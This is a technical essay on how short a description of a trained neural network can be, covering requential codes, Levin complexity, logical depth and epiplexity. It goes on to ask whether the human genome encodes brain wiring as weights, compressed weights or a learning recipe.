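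The code length depends on how much there is to learn from the data. With 5 billion tokens of each kind of data, the code was very short for random strings and endlessly repeating ones, longer for images, and longest for text. A teacher trained on random strings learns nothing, so its predictions never differ much from the student's. The prequential code, by contrast, had similar lengths for random strings, images and text.

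A short code also limits how much a model can have overfitted. There are few short codes, so it is unlikely that any of them describes a model that fits the training data by luck. One of the main terms in the resulting guarantee is C × ln V, where C is the code length per training token in natural units and V is the number of different tokens. With 20 training tokens per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, this term is about 0.4 for a code of one bit per parameter and about 1.5 for a code of four bits, compared with a loss of about 10.8 for random guessing. In Qiu and colleagues' tests on models trained at this ratio, the guarantee from the requential code was better than the one from 4-bit weights and improved as the models got larger. When they instead trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the code kept growing, and the guarantee was best after about one pass.

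### An exact student and an approximate teacher

The message reproduces the student's weights bit for bit, provided the receiver's machine calculates exactly as the sender's does, but it does not reproduce the teacher. A sender could use an existing model such as Olmo 3 as the teacher, but the student trained to imitate it would have different weights and would answer some questions differently. As a way of compressing the original model, this is lossy, like rounding its weights to four bits. Rounding has the advantage of working directly on a finished file, whereas a requential code requires a new training run.

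Researchers can calculate the length of a model's code without transmitting the model. In their experiments, Qiu and colleagues drew each batch directly from the teacher instead of running the selection procedure, since both give the same statistics, and then added up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training.

Producing the actual message would take an impractical amount of computation. Qiu and colleagues' more efficient picking rule examines about 2^KL candidates per step, or about 10⁷⁵ for the batch of 1,000 letters, which has a divergence of 250 bits. The simple rule from the hand-worked step would need an average of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ tries, equal to the largest ratio Q/P for the whole batch. A 100-million-parameter model trained in about 3,800 steps, at one bit per parameter, has a far larger divergence of about 26,000 bits per step.

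A better search algorithm is unlikely to fully remove the problem. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (2025) derives a lower limit on the running time of methods that select from a list of candidates. The limit depends on the largest ratio between the two probabilities, which can be far greater than the average that determines the code length. *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation* (Flamich and Wells, 2024) shows that even for methods that return only an approximate sample, the running time for some pairs of distributions grows faster than every polynomial in the logarithm of that ratio. Flamich and Wells also show that an encoder that knows more about the two distributions can use fewer samples, but the number is still exponential in the divergence.

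In practice, the sender can split each batch into small blocks and send a number for each. This makes the search manageable, but every block adds overhead. Suppose the divergence is spread evenly at a twentieth of a bit per token, which is equivalent to one bit per parameter. By Qiu and colleagues' formulas, blocks of 200 tokens would give a code of about 2.2 bits per parameter and require nearly 700 times the computation of ordinary training from the sender. Blocks of 100 tokens would give about 3.1 bits per parameter and require about 23 times the computation. The receiver's computation is about the same as ordinary training in every case. A usable requential code is therefore conceivable, but it would lose most of its advantage over 4-bit weights.

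The code also includes information that the student later forgets. Networks lose information about old tasks when they train on new ones; Zhang and colleagues measured such losses in a network that learned to tell vehicles apart and then animals. If a student learns a fact in the first week of training and has lost it by the last, the final weights don't contain it, but the code still includes the message that taught it, because the code can only grow. The true complexity of the final weights may therefore be well below one bit per parameter, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how to recover the bits used for forgotten information.

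### A recipe without the data

The comparison below describes a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. In every case, the receiver has the code and software libraries but none of the training data.

| Description | Bits per parameter | What the receiver gets |
|---|---|---|
| Prequential code | 60 or more | The exact weights and all the training data |
| Weights at 16 bits | 16 | The exact weights |
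| Weights after lossless compression | about 11 | The exact weights |
| Weights rounded to four bits | 4 | A slightly different network |
| Requential code | about 1 | A student that performs about as well as its teacher |

A requential message is a training recipe in which a list of choices replaces the data. It is shorter than the list of weights, even without leaving any text out of the count. The ordinary recipe for a language model could achieve this only when the model had seen very little text for its size. The requential message does so by not reproducing the original weights. For someone who wants the original weights and has no copy of the training data, the compressed list of weights, at 11 bits per parameter, is still the shortest description in the table.

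The advantage also depends on how long training lasts. Four-bit weights take the same space however many tokens the model is trained on, while a requential code grows with every step. Qiu and colleagues found that 4-bit weights gave competitive guarantees against overfitting for small models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Olmo 3 7B was trained on 870 tokens per parameter. The largest model in their experiments had 1 billion parameters, so it is still an open question whether encoding the training or the weights would give a shorter description of a student of Olmo's.

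## Short descriptions that take long computations to unpack

Anyone who receives a training recipe or a requential message has to train the network before using it. Kolmogorov complexity depends only on program length, so a program that prints the weights in a second and an equally short one that takes a century count as equally good descriptions, though the difference matters to someone who wants a working model.

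### The cost of training and the cost of running

Finzi and colleagues use two standard estimates of a language model's computation. Running a model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N per token, because calculating the gradients takes about another 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations.

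Olmo 3 32B trained on about 5.8 trillion tokens over its three stages, so its training took about

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

Writing a 1,000-token answer takes 64 trillion operations. A processor that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second would need 0.16 seconds for the answer, or somewhat longer in practice because it also has to fetch the weights from memory. The training would take the same processor 88 years, or a thousand of them about a month. Copying the 64-gigabyte file of weights over a one-gigabit connection takes about nine minutes.

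The ratio of training computation to computation per token of use is 6ND divided by 2N, or 3D, so it doesn't depend on the model's size. Training Olmo 3 32B takes as much computation as running the finished model on 17 trillion tokens. For a receiver who plans to process a million tokens, rebuilding the model from its recipe would take 17 million times as much computation as using it.

### Adding the logarithm of the running time

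The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that charges for both length and time. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) motivates it with the example of a very short program that runs for a million years before giving an answer. Levin's complexity is

Kt(x) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t,

where p is any program that outputs x and t is the number of steps it takes.

The logarithm comes from a search method that Levin also devised. The method, described in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017), runs all programs side by side and gives each a share of the time proportional to 2 to the power of minus its length. A program one bit longer gets half the share, so it takes twice as long to run the same number of steps. A 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps therefore finishes at about the same point in the search as a 5-bit program that needs 32,000.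 For both, the length plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps is about 20 bits.

Unlike K, Kt is computable. Once a program with a total of B bits is known, any program with a lower total must finish within 2ᴮ steps, so a search can stop each program at that limit, including those that would never halt.

For Olmo 3 32B, suppose the receiver already has the training data and the code takes up 100 megabytes, which is a generous allowance. Counting each operation or copied bit as one step gives these totals:

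| Description | Length in bits | Steps to unpack | log₂ of the steps | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 800 million | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 80 | 800,000,080 |
| List of weights | 512 billion | 5 × 10¹¹ | 39 | 512,000,000,039 |

Training takes about 2 trillion times as many steps as copying, but this adds only 41 bits to the total. A training run a million times longer would add another 20. Even a computation too long to run in practice would add very little. Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess, and the running time of a program that examined all of them to find the best move would add 400 bits, or 50 bytes.

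The recipe's advantage over the weights is therefore almost as large under Kt as under K. Kt counts a doubling of running time as one extra bit, which makes sense for someone searching blindly through programs, because each extra bit doubles the work. A receiver who already has the recipe doesn't need to search for it, but does have to run the training.

Unlike Kt, a fixed time limit can exclude the recipe entirely. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) discusses Kt alongside a measure that counts only programs that finish within a chosen number of steps. With a limit of 10²² steps, about nine months on the processor above, the recipe takes too long to qualify, so the shortest known description of Olmo's weights is the losslessly compressed list, at about 350 billion bits. Once the limit passes 1.1 × 10²⁴ steps, the recipe qualifies and the shortest known description is 800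 million bits.

### Logical depth

In *Complexity in the Universe*, the IBM physicist Charles Bennett proposes to measure an object by its logical depth, the amount of computation that probably went into it. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) recounts why Bennett thought the running time of the shortest program that outputs the object was too fragile a definition of depth. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long and takes a year, but a 1,001-bit program produces the same object in a second, a single bit decides whether the object counts as deep.

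Bennett's later blog post, *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), gives a more robust definition. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that outputs it in fewer than d steps could be compressed by at least s bits. In other words, any account in which the object arose quickly must include at least s bits of unexplained assumptions.

A string of coin tosses is shallow because it can hardly be compressed, so a program that contains the string and prints it is close to the shortest possible, and it runs quickly. A string of zeros is also shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. Untrained weights are shallow too, since a short program can quickly generate them from a seed. Bennett's candidate for a deep string is the second million digits of pi. They look random, and the only short program known for them must also compute the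 first million digits, though nobody has proved that there is no shortcut.

Suppose that Olmo's recipe is close to the shortest program that produces its weights from the training data, and that no program of similar length is much faster. The program that copies out the weights is then compressible by more than 511 billion bits, so it doesn't count as a plausible origin. Relative to the data, the weights are about 10²⁴ steps deep. Depth therefore preserves the full 2-trillion-fold difference in running time between the recipe and the copying program, which Kt reduces to 41 bits.

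The recipe itself may be shallow, because copying out 100 megabytes of code takes under a billion steps. Bennett calls an object "ambitious" if it starts a computer on a long computation but contains no evidence that anyone has carried the computation out. A recipe is ambitious in this sense. Trained weights do contain such evidence, if the two assumptions about shortcuts are right. Bennett also proved that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, which he calls the "slow growth law".

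Both assumptions are unproven, and the conclusion depends on giving the receiver the data. Without the data, the shortest known description of Olmo's weights is the compressed list, which unpacks quickly, so there is no comparable reason to call them deep. AlphaZero is a better candidate because its recipe is much shorter than its weights even though the receiver gets no data.

Random choices in training don't change a network's logical depth much. Bennett imagines replacing every chance event in the Earth's history with the output of a pseudorandom generator. The living things in that world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity, but about the same logical depth as real ones.

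### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Depth is a number of steps, so it doesn't measure how much there is to learn from a dataset. Finzi and colleagues introduced a measure of this in January 2026. It divides the information in data into structure that a learner with limited computing time can use and a remainder that looks random to that learner.

Let X be a dataset drawn at random from some source. A model P is a program that can generate such datasets and calculate the probability of any given one, both within T steps. Let P* be the model that minimises

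|P| + the average of log₂ 1/P(X),

which is the length of the model plus the length of the data when encoded with it. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the average length of the data under P*.

Suppose there are only three candidate models for some 10,000-bit dataset:

| Model | Length of model | Length of data | Total | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
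| Treats the data as coin tosses | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 10 thousand |
| Uses a catalogue of common patterns | 2,000 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 1 million |
| Simulates the source | 500 | 3,000 | 3,500 | 1 trillion |

A learner limited to 10 thousand steps has to use the coin-toss model, so the epiplexity is 100 bits. With a million steps, the catalogue gives the shortest total, and the epiplexity rises to 2,000 bits. With a trillion steps, the learner can run the simulation and no longer needs the catalogue, so the epiplexity falls to 500 bits. The entropy falls with each increase in the step limit.

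Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train networks of various sizes and estimate each network's description length from its training run, using requential coding where possible. Their time limit covers both training the network and running it on the data. The result depends on the networks they tried, and a shorter program that is just as fast may exist.

Their theorem that n bits of pseudorandom output take nearly n bits to describe without the seed also limits how much structure an observer can find in them. If ε is the largest advantage that any feasible test has in telling the output from coin tosses, then for an observer limited to polynomial time,

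H > n − 2 − nε and S ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. If a 256-bit seed produces a million bits and ε is negligible, the observer sees about a million bits of randomness and almost no structure.

The proof uses a good model as a test for randomness. Probabilities add up to at most 1, so no model can save 10 or more bits on more than one in 1,024 possible strings. If a fast model saved that much on the generator's output noticeably more often, it could distinguish the output from coin tosses, which is impossible if the generator is good. With a fast model, the data part therefore takes nearly n bits. Treating the output as coin tosses takes only n bits plus a constant in total, so the fast model that gives the shortest total can be only slightly longer than the coin-toss model.

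The same million bits are simple under Kt, or under K with a generous time limit, because the generator is short and fast. The measures differ partly because a program that prints one particular output can contain its seed, whereas a model in Finzi and colleagues' definition has to predict outputs whose seeds it doesn't know. With unlimited time, such a model could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, and the entropy would fall to about 256 bits.

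### Three rules for a row of cells

To see whether computation can also produce structure, Finzi and colleagues trained language models on elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells, with values of 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A cell's next value depends only on its own current value and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations of values, so eight bits specify the whole rule. The rule's number is those bits read in binary.

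| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 54 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The models received a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Each starting row had evolved for 1,000 steps from a random one, so that it was typical of its rule. The researchers varied the networks' width and depth and estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens of final rows.

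Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps the flips cancel and the pattern has moved 48 places. The models learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30 the models made no progress, so entropy was as high as possible and epiplexity was close to zero. Under rule 54 the loss fell slowly throughout training, entropy was moderate, and epiplexity was high.

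The three datasets took the same amount of computation to produce, and their programs differed by only a few bits. By the classical measures, the final rows contain almost no information beyond the starting rows, because anyone with the rule can compute them exactly. But the models learned almost nothing from two of the datasets and a great deal from the third. A long computation from a short program therefore doesn't guarantee useful structure.

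The results also depend on the learner's compute budget. In another test, a model did learn to predict the outcome of rule 30 when the rule ran for eight steps instead of 48. Finzi and colleagues also trained models on 64 steps of rule 54. Some predicted the final row directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row. At low budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity rose with more computation. Those models were probably learning how small moving patterns travel and collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step models suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned to apply the rule itself, much like the simulator in the three-model example.

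Assuming secure cryptography is possible, Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size. They acknowledge that this lower bound is very modest, far below the growth they estimate for natural data in their experiments.

### Is the information new?

Finzi and colleagues conclude that computation can create information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) had made a similar claim about intercepted messages. An encrypted message may contain an opponent's plans in principle, but it is useless until someone decrypts it, so decryption creates "usable information".

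The classical reply is that processing only makes existing information easier to get at. The limit that a recipe sets on the complexity of its weights applies to the output of any deterministic program f:

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c.

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) states the corresponding result in Shannon's theory, that processing data can make a calculation tractable but can't "create information out of thin air". *Data Checklist* (2024) describes the gain from processing in the same way, even though it uses a measure of usable information.

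Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, work out what easier access is worth. They consider tasks whose solutions a program can check, such as proving a theorem. A solver with unlimited time needs no training for these, because it can try every candidate. Training only makes it faster, and they prove that for an ideal solver

log₂ (greatest possible speed-up) = the number of bits that the training data and the solution share.

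Thirty shared bits can make the search about a billion times faster. The complexity of the source limits the speed-up, but the limit is loose for any source that matters here. For example, data from a source with a 1,000-bit program could allow a speed-up of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Having already done the training can therefore help enormously, even if the training recipe is short.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. This supports the classical view only when the learner has enough compute to run the code. Rule 54 takes eight bits to state, so giving a small model the rule would save it very little. The small model lacks the computation needed to apply the rule 64 times.

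The two sides accept the same measurements but disagree about whether "information" should depend on what the observer can compute. The better choice depends on the use. For an archivist who can rerun the training, AlphaZero's weights add almost no information to the program that produced them, and regenerating them if they were deleted would take only computing time. A player with an ordinary laptop can't finish running that program, or the even shorter one that searches every possible game, so the 47 megabytes of weights hold chess knowledge that the player couldn't get from either program.

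## What the genome specifies about a brain

Like AlphaZero's program, the human genome is far shorter than the network that grows from it. AlphaZero needs only a computer, but a child starts from a working egg cell and then takes in years of experience. The egg cell, the experience and chance all help to shape the brain.

### 750 megabytes and 100 trillion synapses

One copy of the human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters (A, C, G or T), so it takes two bits:

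3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes.

Other sources give different sizes for the same sequence. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, rounds up to about a gigabyte. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), mentions three gigabytes, which is the size of the sequence as a text file with one byte per letter. A person inherits two copies, but they differ at only about one position in a thousand, so describing the second adds less than 10 megabytes. The amount that matters for the brain is probably well below 750 megabytes, since the genome also specifies the rest of the body and much of it has no known function.

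The human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with at least 1,000 synapses (connections), which makes at least 10¹⁴ in total. Some estimates go up to 10¹⁵. The length of a complete list depends on how many bits each synapse takes. *Lost in translation*, a paper on variation between brains, uses one bit but calls even that implausibly low. One bit is enough only if the receiver already knows where the synapses could be. Zador instead counts the bits needed to identify the neuron at the other end, which is log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits per synapse.

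| Synapses | Bits per synapse | Length of the list | Multiple of the genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 1 | 12.5 terabytes | 17,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 125 terabytes | 170,000 |
| 10¹⁴ | 37 | 460 terabytes | 620,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 37 | 4,600 terabytes | 6.2 million |

The gap therefore ranges from about four orders of magnitude to six or slightly more. Zador's figure of "at least six" is the value in the third row, rounded up.

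An efficient code could shorten the addresses. The order of a neuron's 1,000 targets doesn't matter, and leaving it out saves about 8.5 bits per synapse. If the targets all lie among the nearest 100,000 neurons, an address takes 17 bits instead of 37. With both savings, each synapse takes about eight bits, and the list is still more than 100,000 times as long as the genome. Recording synaptic strengths would add a few bits per synapse, though Zador suspects synapses are too noisy for their strengths to need much precision.

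The genome of a small enough animal has room to list every connection between its neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Recording whether each pair of neurons is connected, in each direction, takes 302 × 302, or about 91,000, bits. The worm's genome has 100 million base pairs, which can hold 200 million bits.

### Weights, compressed weights or a recipe

One view is that the genome stores something like finished weights. Evolution is then the training run that produced them, an outer loop that selects among whole animals over many generations. Karpathy started from roughly this position in his October 2025 interview with Patel. His example was a newborn zebra's ability to run after its mother within minutes, which he took to be innate. He said evolution must have some way of encoding the weights "in ATCGs", though he had no idea how.

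On a second reading, compressed weights, the genome holds a much shorter code, which development expands into connections that already work. Zador defends a version of this view. He points out that a single rule, "connect to your four nearest neighbours", specifies a grid of any size, although a brain wired that way could do little.

According to the recipe reading, the genome specifies a learner: the brain's large-scale layout, the rules by which connections change, and the signals that mark success and failure. The world supplies the data, so the genome would correspond to nanochat's code and childhood experience to the training text.

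Compressed weights and a training recipe are both short programs with long outputs, but they differ in whether the program needs outside data. Zador's list of wiring rules includes "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", given the rules of the game. That is AlphaZero's recipe, and because it requires no human games, it is also a compressed form of AlphaZero's weights. For an animal that learns from its surroundings, the recipe is not a compressed form of the weights, so the two readings of the genome lead to different predictions.

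| | Weights | Compressed weights | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the genome | At least as large as the list of connections | Large enough for the wiring rules | Large enough for the learning rules, however much the animal ends up knowing |
| Ability at birth | Nearly complete | High wherever evolution favoured it | None in the parts that learn |
| Two animals with the same genome | The same connections | The same layout, and the same details if development is free of chance | Different connections after different experiences |

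A mammal's genome is too small to list a weight for every synapse, as Patel immediately objected. He argued that evolution therefore looks more like a search for the algorithm that does the lifetime learning. Karpathy agreed, saying that the weights are obviously not stored in the DNA, that "some dramatic compression" must be going on, and that the genome encodes some learning algorithms. He had moved from the first reading to a mixture of the other two.

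A mixture is plausible, because different parts of one brain could work differently. The worm's genome, unlike a mammal's, is large enough to hold a plain list, but that doesn't show that it contains one.

### The egg cell as the decoding machine

A description needs a decoder, and the genome's decoder is a living cell. According to *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024), the fertilised egg inherits DNA packaged with proteins that leave some stretches open for reading and close off others, along with a stock of proteins that do the reading. As the egg divides, each new type of cell has its own set of proteins and reads different parts of the genome, so the embryo keeps building new decoders. Much of development, such as protein folding and the shaping of membranes, follows from physics that the genome doesn't have to encode.

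The earlier bound for a training recipe has a counterpart here. For a receiver who has the egg and the laws of physics,

K(wiring | egg, physics) ≤ |genome| + |experience| + |record of chance events| + c.

The genome alone is not a complete description of a brain. A file with all 3 billion of its letters would be useless without a cell to put them in, just as microgpt's 200 lines are useless without a Python interpreter.

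It is harder to say how much information the egg adds. Mitchell and Cheney note that the mother's genome directed the making of the egg's proteins and the marks on its DNA. The egg is thus like a compiler written in its own language. The source code fully describes the compiler, but compiling that code requires a working copy. Much the same egg also serves as the decoder for every member of the species, so it counts only once however many brains are described, like the software libraries in the earlier comparisons. The egg can't close the gap by holding a list of synapses, because it has no neurons.

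Mitchell and Cheney compare the genome to the compressed code inside a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress images and to generate similar ones from the compressed code. Evolution corresponds to the encoder and development to the decoder. In their account, the genome does specify a network with weights, but it is a network of genes that regulate one another, and its weights are the strengths with which proteins bind to DNA. It would therefore be correct to call the genome a set of weights, as long as this refers to the gene network's weights rather than the brain's.

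The comparison with an autoencoder explains several things that a comparison with a blueprint doesn't. No stretch of DNA corresponds to a particular part of the body, most traits depend on many genes, and two organisms grown from the same code are similar but not identical. The comparison is weaker on where the information is stored. In an autoencoder, most of what the system knows about horses is in the decoder's trained weights, and the code for one image is tiny. If development worked like that, most of the information would be in the egg cell and little in the DNA. But Mitchell and Cheney themselves observe that the genome directs the making of its decoder, which suggests the opposite. They also leave open how much the cells' own physics contributes to development, which anyone trying to count the bits would want to know.

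Developmental Systems Theory gives the genome no special status among inherited resources, which also include the cell and the environment. Mitchell and Cheney find this too vague to model anything. Every term in the bound above is necessary, which is consistent with the theory, but the terms can have very different lengths.

### Squeezing a trained network through a small one

If the genome holds compressed weights, a working network should still work after being compressed into a much smaller description and rebuilt from it. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* with two kinds of network. The p-network, for phenotype, performs a task. The g-network, for genome, is much smaller. It takes the labels of two neurons in the p-network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons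 produces the whole p-network.

Their network for recognising handwritten digits has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, 800 hidden units and ten outputs, with 636,010 weights in all. Each neuron has a ten-bit label. For a pixel, five bits give the column and five the row. The g-network reads two labels, or 20 bits, passes them through layers of 30 and 10 units, and returns one number. It has

(20 × 30 + 30) + (30 × 10 + 10) + (10 + 1) = 951 parameters.

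Two of these, one for each layer of connections, plus 71 numbers for the constants, come to 1,973 numbers in total. They generate 322 times as many weights.

In each round, Shuvaev and colleagues trained the p-network on 10,000 images, trained the g-networks to approximate the resulting weights, and used the g-networks' output as the p-network's starting weights for the next round. After 500 rounds, they tested the p-network with the weights the g-networks had produced, before any further training.

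| Task | Compression | Accuracy before further training | Accuracy after full ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10% in each case. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy on the digits fell to chance, so the g-networks had captured where each weight belongs as well as the typical sizes. In the video game BeamRider, a network whose 3.3 million weights had been compressed about 3,500-fold played almost as well as a trained one.

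The compression ratios depend heavily on how oversized the original network was. A plain linear classifier has 7,850 parameters and gets about 92% of the digits right. The g-networks do slightly better with 1,973 parameters, a reduction by a factor of about 4 rather than 322. Li and colleagues achieved a factor of 266 at about 88% accuracy using random subspaces, which have nothing to do with biology. So the result shows that a working digit classifier has a short description, as other methods had already shown.

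A human brain would need a compression factor of at least 17,000. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method can reach very high ratios because the g-network takes only the neurons' labels as input, and label length grows slowly with the number of neurons. A brain of 10¹¹ neurons needs labels of 37 bits, less than four times as long as those for the digit network. But this shows only that a small g-network can generate a vast number of connections, not that those connections would preserve a brain's useful behaviour. The gap between genome and wiring is also largest in the animals that learn the most.

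Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure is also unlike evolution. The weights that the p-network learned feed straight back into the g-network, as if parents could write what they had learned into their children's DNA. The experiment shows that good short genomes exist for these tasks, but not that mutation and selection would find them.

### Does the squeeze help with new tasks?

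Zador suggested that the small size of the human genome might be an advantage. Human DNA could have been longer, since one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size. A small genome might pass on general wiring rules while leaving out details that suit only one situation. If so, a network whose wiring has been compressed in this way should adapt well to related tasks.

Shuvaev and colleagues found mixed results when they trained networks generated for one task on another. Networks generated for handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than networks with random weights, apparently because they had to unlearn the digits first. Moving from CIFAR-10 photographs to pictures of house numbers worked much better. A network with random weights needed about 20 passes through the data, while one generated by the g-networks needed only one. A network that started with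 all the trained CIFAR-10 weights also needed one pass, but the g-networks used 92 times fewer numbers.

The advantage was in the early layers. With only the first layer transferred, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes and the uncompressed version after 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. On the original photographs, compression had no effect on learning speed. The network started from a higher score and then followed the same curve as any other.

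The clearest evidence that a bottleneck improves behaviour came from a simulated running animal. After ordinary training, the animal often moved oddly, for example by sliding along on its back, but it ran normally when controlled by networks that had passed through the bottleneck. When the researchers increased gravity by half, all the networks did badly at first, and the compressed ones recovered faster. However, this task used the mildest compression, only 4.9-fold.

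*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to networks with memory. In one of its two tasks, the network reports whether the number of ones among the last few digits of a sequence is odd or even. The network is a chain of identical modules with 20 to 80 neurons each. Whenever it gets more than 98% of the answers right, it gains another module and must remember one more digit. A g-network generates only the connections from each module to the next. For each connection, it takes the indices of the two neurons and the module as input.

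With 80 neurons per module and a memory of 40 digits, those connections number about 240,000. Direct training adjusts every one, whereas the g-network has a few thousand parameters by a rough count and hardly grows as the chain gets longer. The generated connections are also far more regular. The average correlation between one pair of modules' connections and the next pair's was 0.67 to 0.90, compared with 0.05 to 0.14 when the connections were trained directly.

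Hamidi and colleagues also report that the generated networks withstand random disturbance better, at least with small modules. This result is less certain because they added noise of the same absolute size to both kinds of network, although the weights differ in scale and a given amount of noise does less harm to larger weights. They did not test transfer to other tasks. The networks also cannot do anything when first generated, because the final connections that read out the answer still have to be trained on examples. The study is closer to a hybrid, in which a short code specifies most of the wiring and experience completes it.

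A third group, Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026), grew networks by simulated chemistry in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*. Each genome has 54 numbers that govern how chemicals spread across a grid, when cells divide, and where their connections grow. This is much closer to how an embryo develops than a g-network is, but the genome isn't much of a bottleneck. The example network they show has 7 neurons and 13 connections, fewer than the numbers in its genome.

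### What identical genomes leave open

The length of the list of synapses doesn't prove that the genome leaves the details open, because a shorter description may exist. A grid of 10¹⁴ connections wired by a single rule would take 12.5 terabytes to list at one bit each, yet have almost no complexity. A short genome could even generate wiring that looks completely irregular, just as a random seed generates a network's untrained weights. *Lost in translation* concludes from the size of the gap between the genome and the list of synapses that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. This follows only if the wiring is incompressible, which nobody can prove for a brain or a weight file.

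If the genome determined the wiring, as the 54 numbers do in Medvid and colleagues' simulation, two animals with identical genomes would have the same connections. Zador notes that in inbred worms the wiring is "largely the same" from one individual to the next. But in 2021 Daniel Witvliet and colleagues published wiring diagrams for the brains of eight genetically identical worms of different ages, and about two-fifths of the connections between pairs of cells varied between individuals with no consistent relation to age, though these tended to be the weaker ones. The worm's genome has some 2,000 times the room needed to list every connection, so a shortage of space cannot explain this variation.

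Such differences can affect behaviour. In fruit flies, Gerit Linneweber and colleagues (2020) studied a group of visual neurons whose wiring differs between the left and right sides of the brain. The size of this difference varies from fly to fly and isn't inherited. Flies with more asymmetric wiring walked more directly towards an object. Mitchell and Cheney attribute such variation to random collisions between molecules. They say it is typical even of genetically identical organisms raised in practically identical surroundings, and see it as a normal part of development that the genome has to tolerate.

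Brain development is like a training run that draws random numbers without recording the seed. Shuvaev and colleagues leave this randomness out of their model, in which the same g-network always produces the same p-network, but they suggest adding rules such as "connect to about 10% of nearby neighbours". Such a short rule determines the kind of network that grows, but not the particular network. Similarly, a training recipe without the seed produces a classifier with about 90% accuracy, but nobody can predict its individual answers.

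Experience could account for a large part of the remaining bits in an adult. Twenty years of waking life last about 420 million seconds, so filling 10¹⁴ bits would take about 240,000 bits a second. Estimates for the output of a single human eye run to about 10 million bits a second, while the genome comes to about 14 bits for each of those seconds. The eye's output is only a limit on what could come in, and most of it is repetitive or soon forgotten, but it shows that the world can supply far more information than the genome. None of these studies measures how a mammal's wiring divides between the genome, experience and chance. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) mentions twins as a reminder that people with the same genes can lead very different lives, which also suggests a role for experience but doesn't quantify it.

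### Behaviour at birth

The recipe reading is hardest to defend for animals that can do things before they have had time to learn them. Zador's examples include spiders, which hatch ready to hunt, and colts, which walk within hours of birth. His best example is a foster experiment with two closely related species of deer mice that dig very different burrows. Mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) adds newly hatched turtles that head for the sea, and evidence that human fetuses respond to face-like shapes.

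Zador also argues from evolution. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth and a rival starts at 50% and takes a month to catch up. If they end up equally good, the first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive the month. Evolution favours learning only when it leads to a higher final level, for example when food is in a different place for every generation. From this he concludes that most animal behaviour is innate, although humans, with their long childhoods, are the exception. He also concludes that training a neural network corresponds to evolution and lifetime learning combined.

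The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, accepts nearly all of this evidence but argues that it applies only to a small part of the brain. He proposes that the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, which make up about 90% of the human brain's volume, learn from scratch, meaning that their output is no more useful than chance until they have learned something. The brainstem and the hypothalamus work from birth. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird, wired directly to another that makes them run. In his scheme, compressed weights describe the brainstem and a training recipe describes almost everything else.

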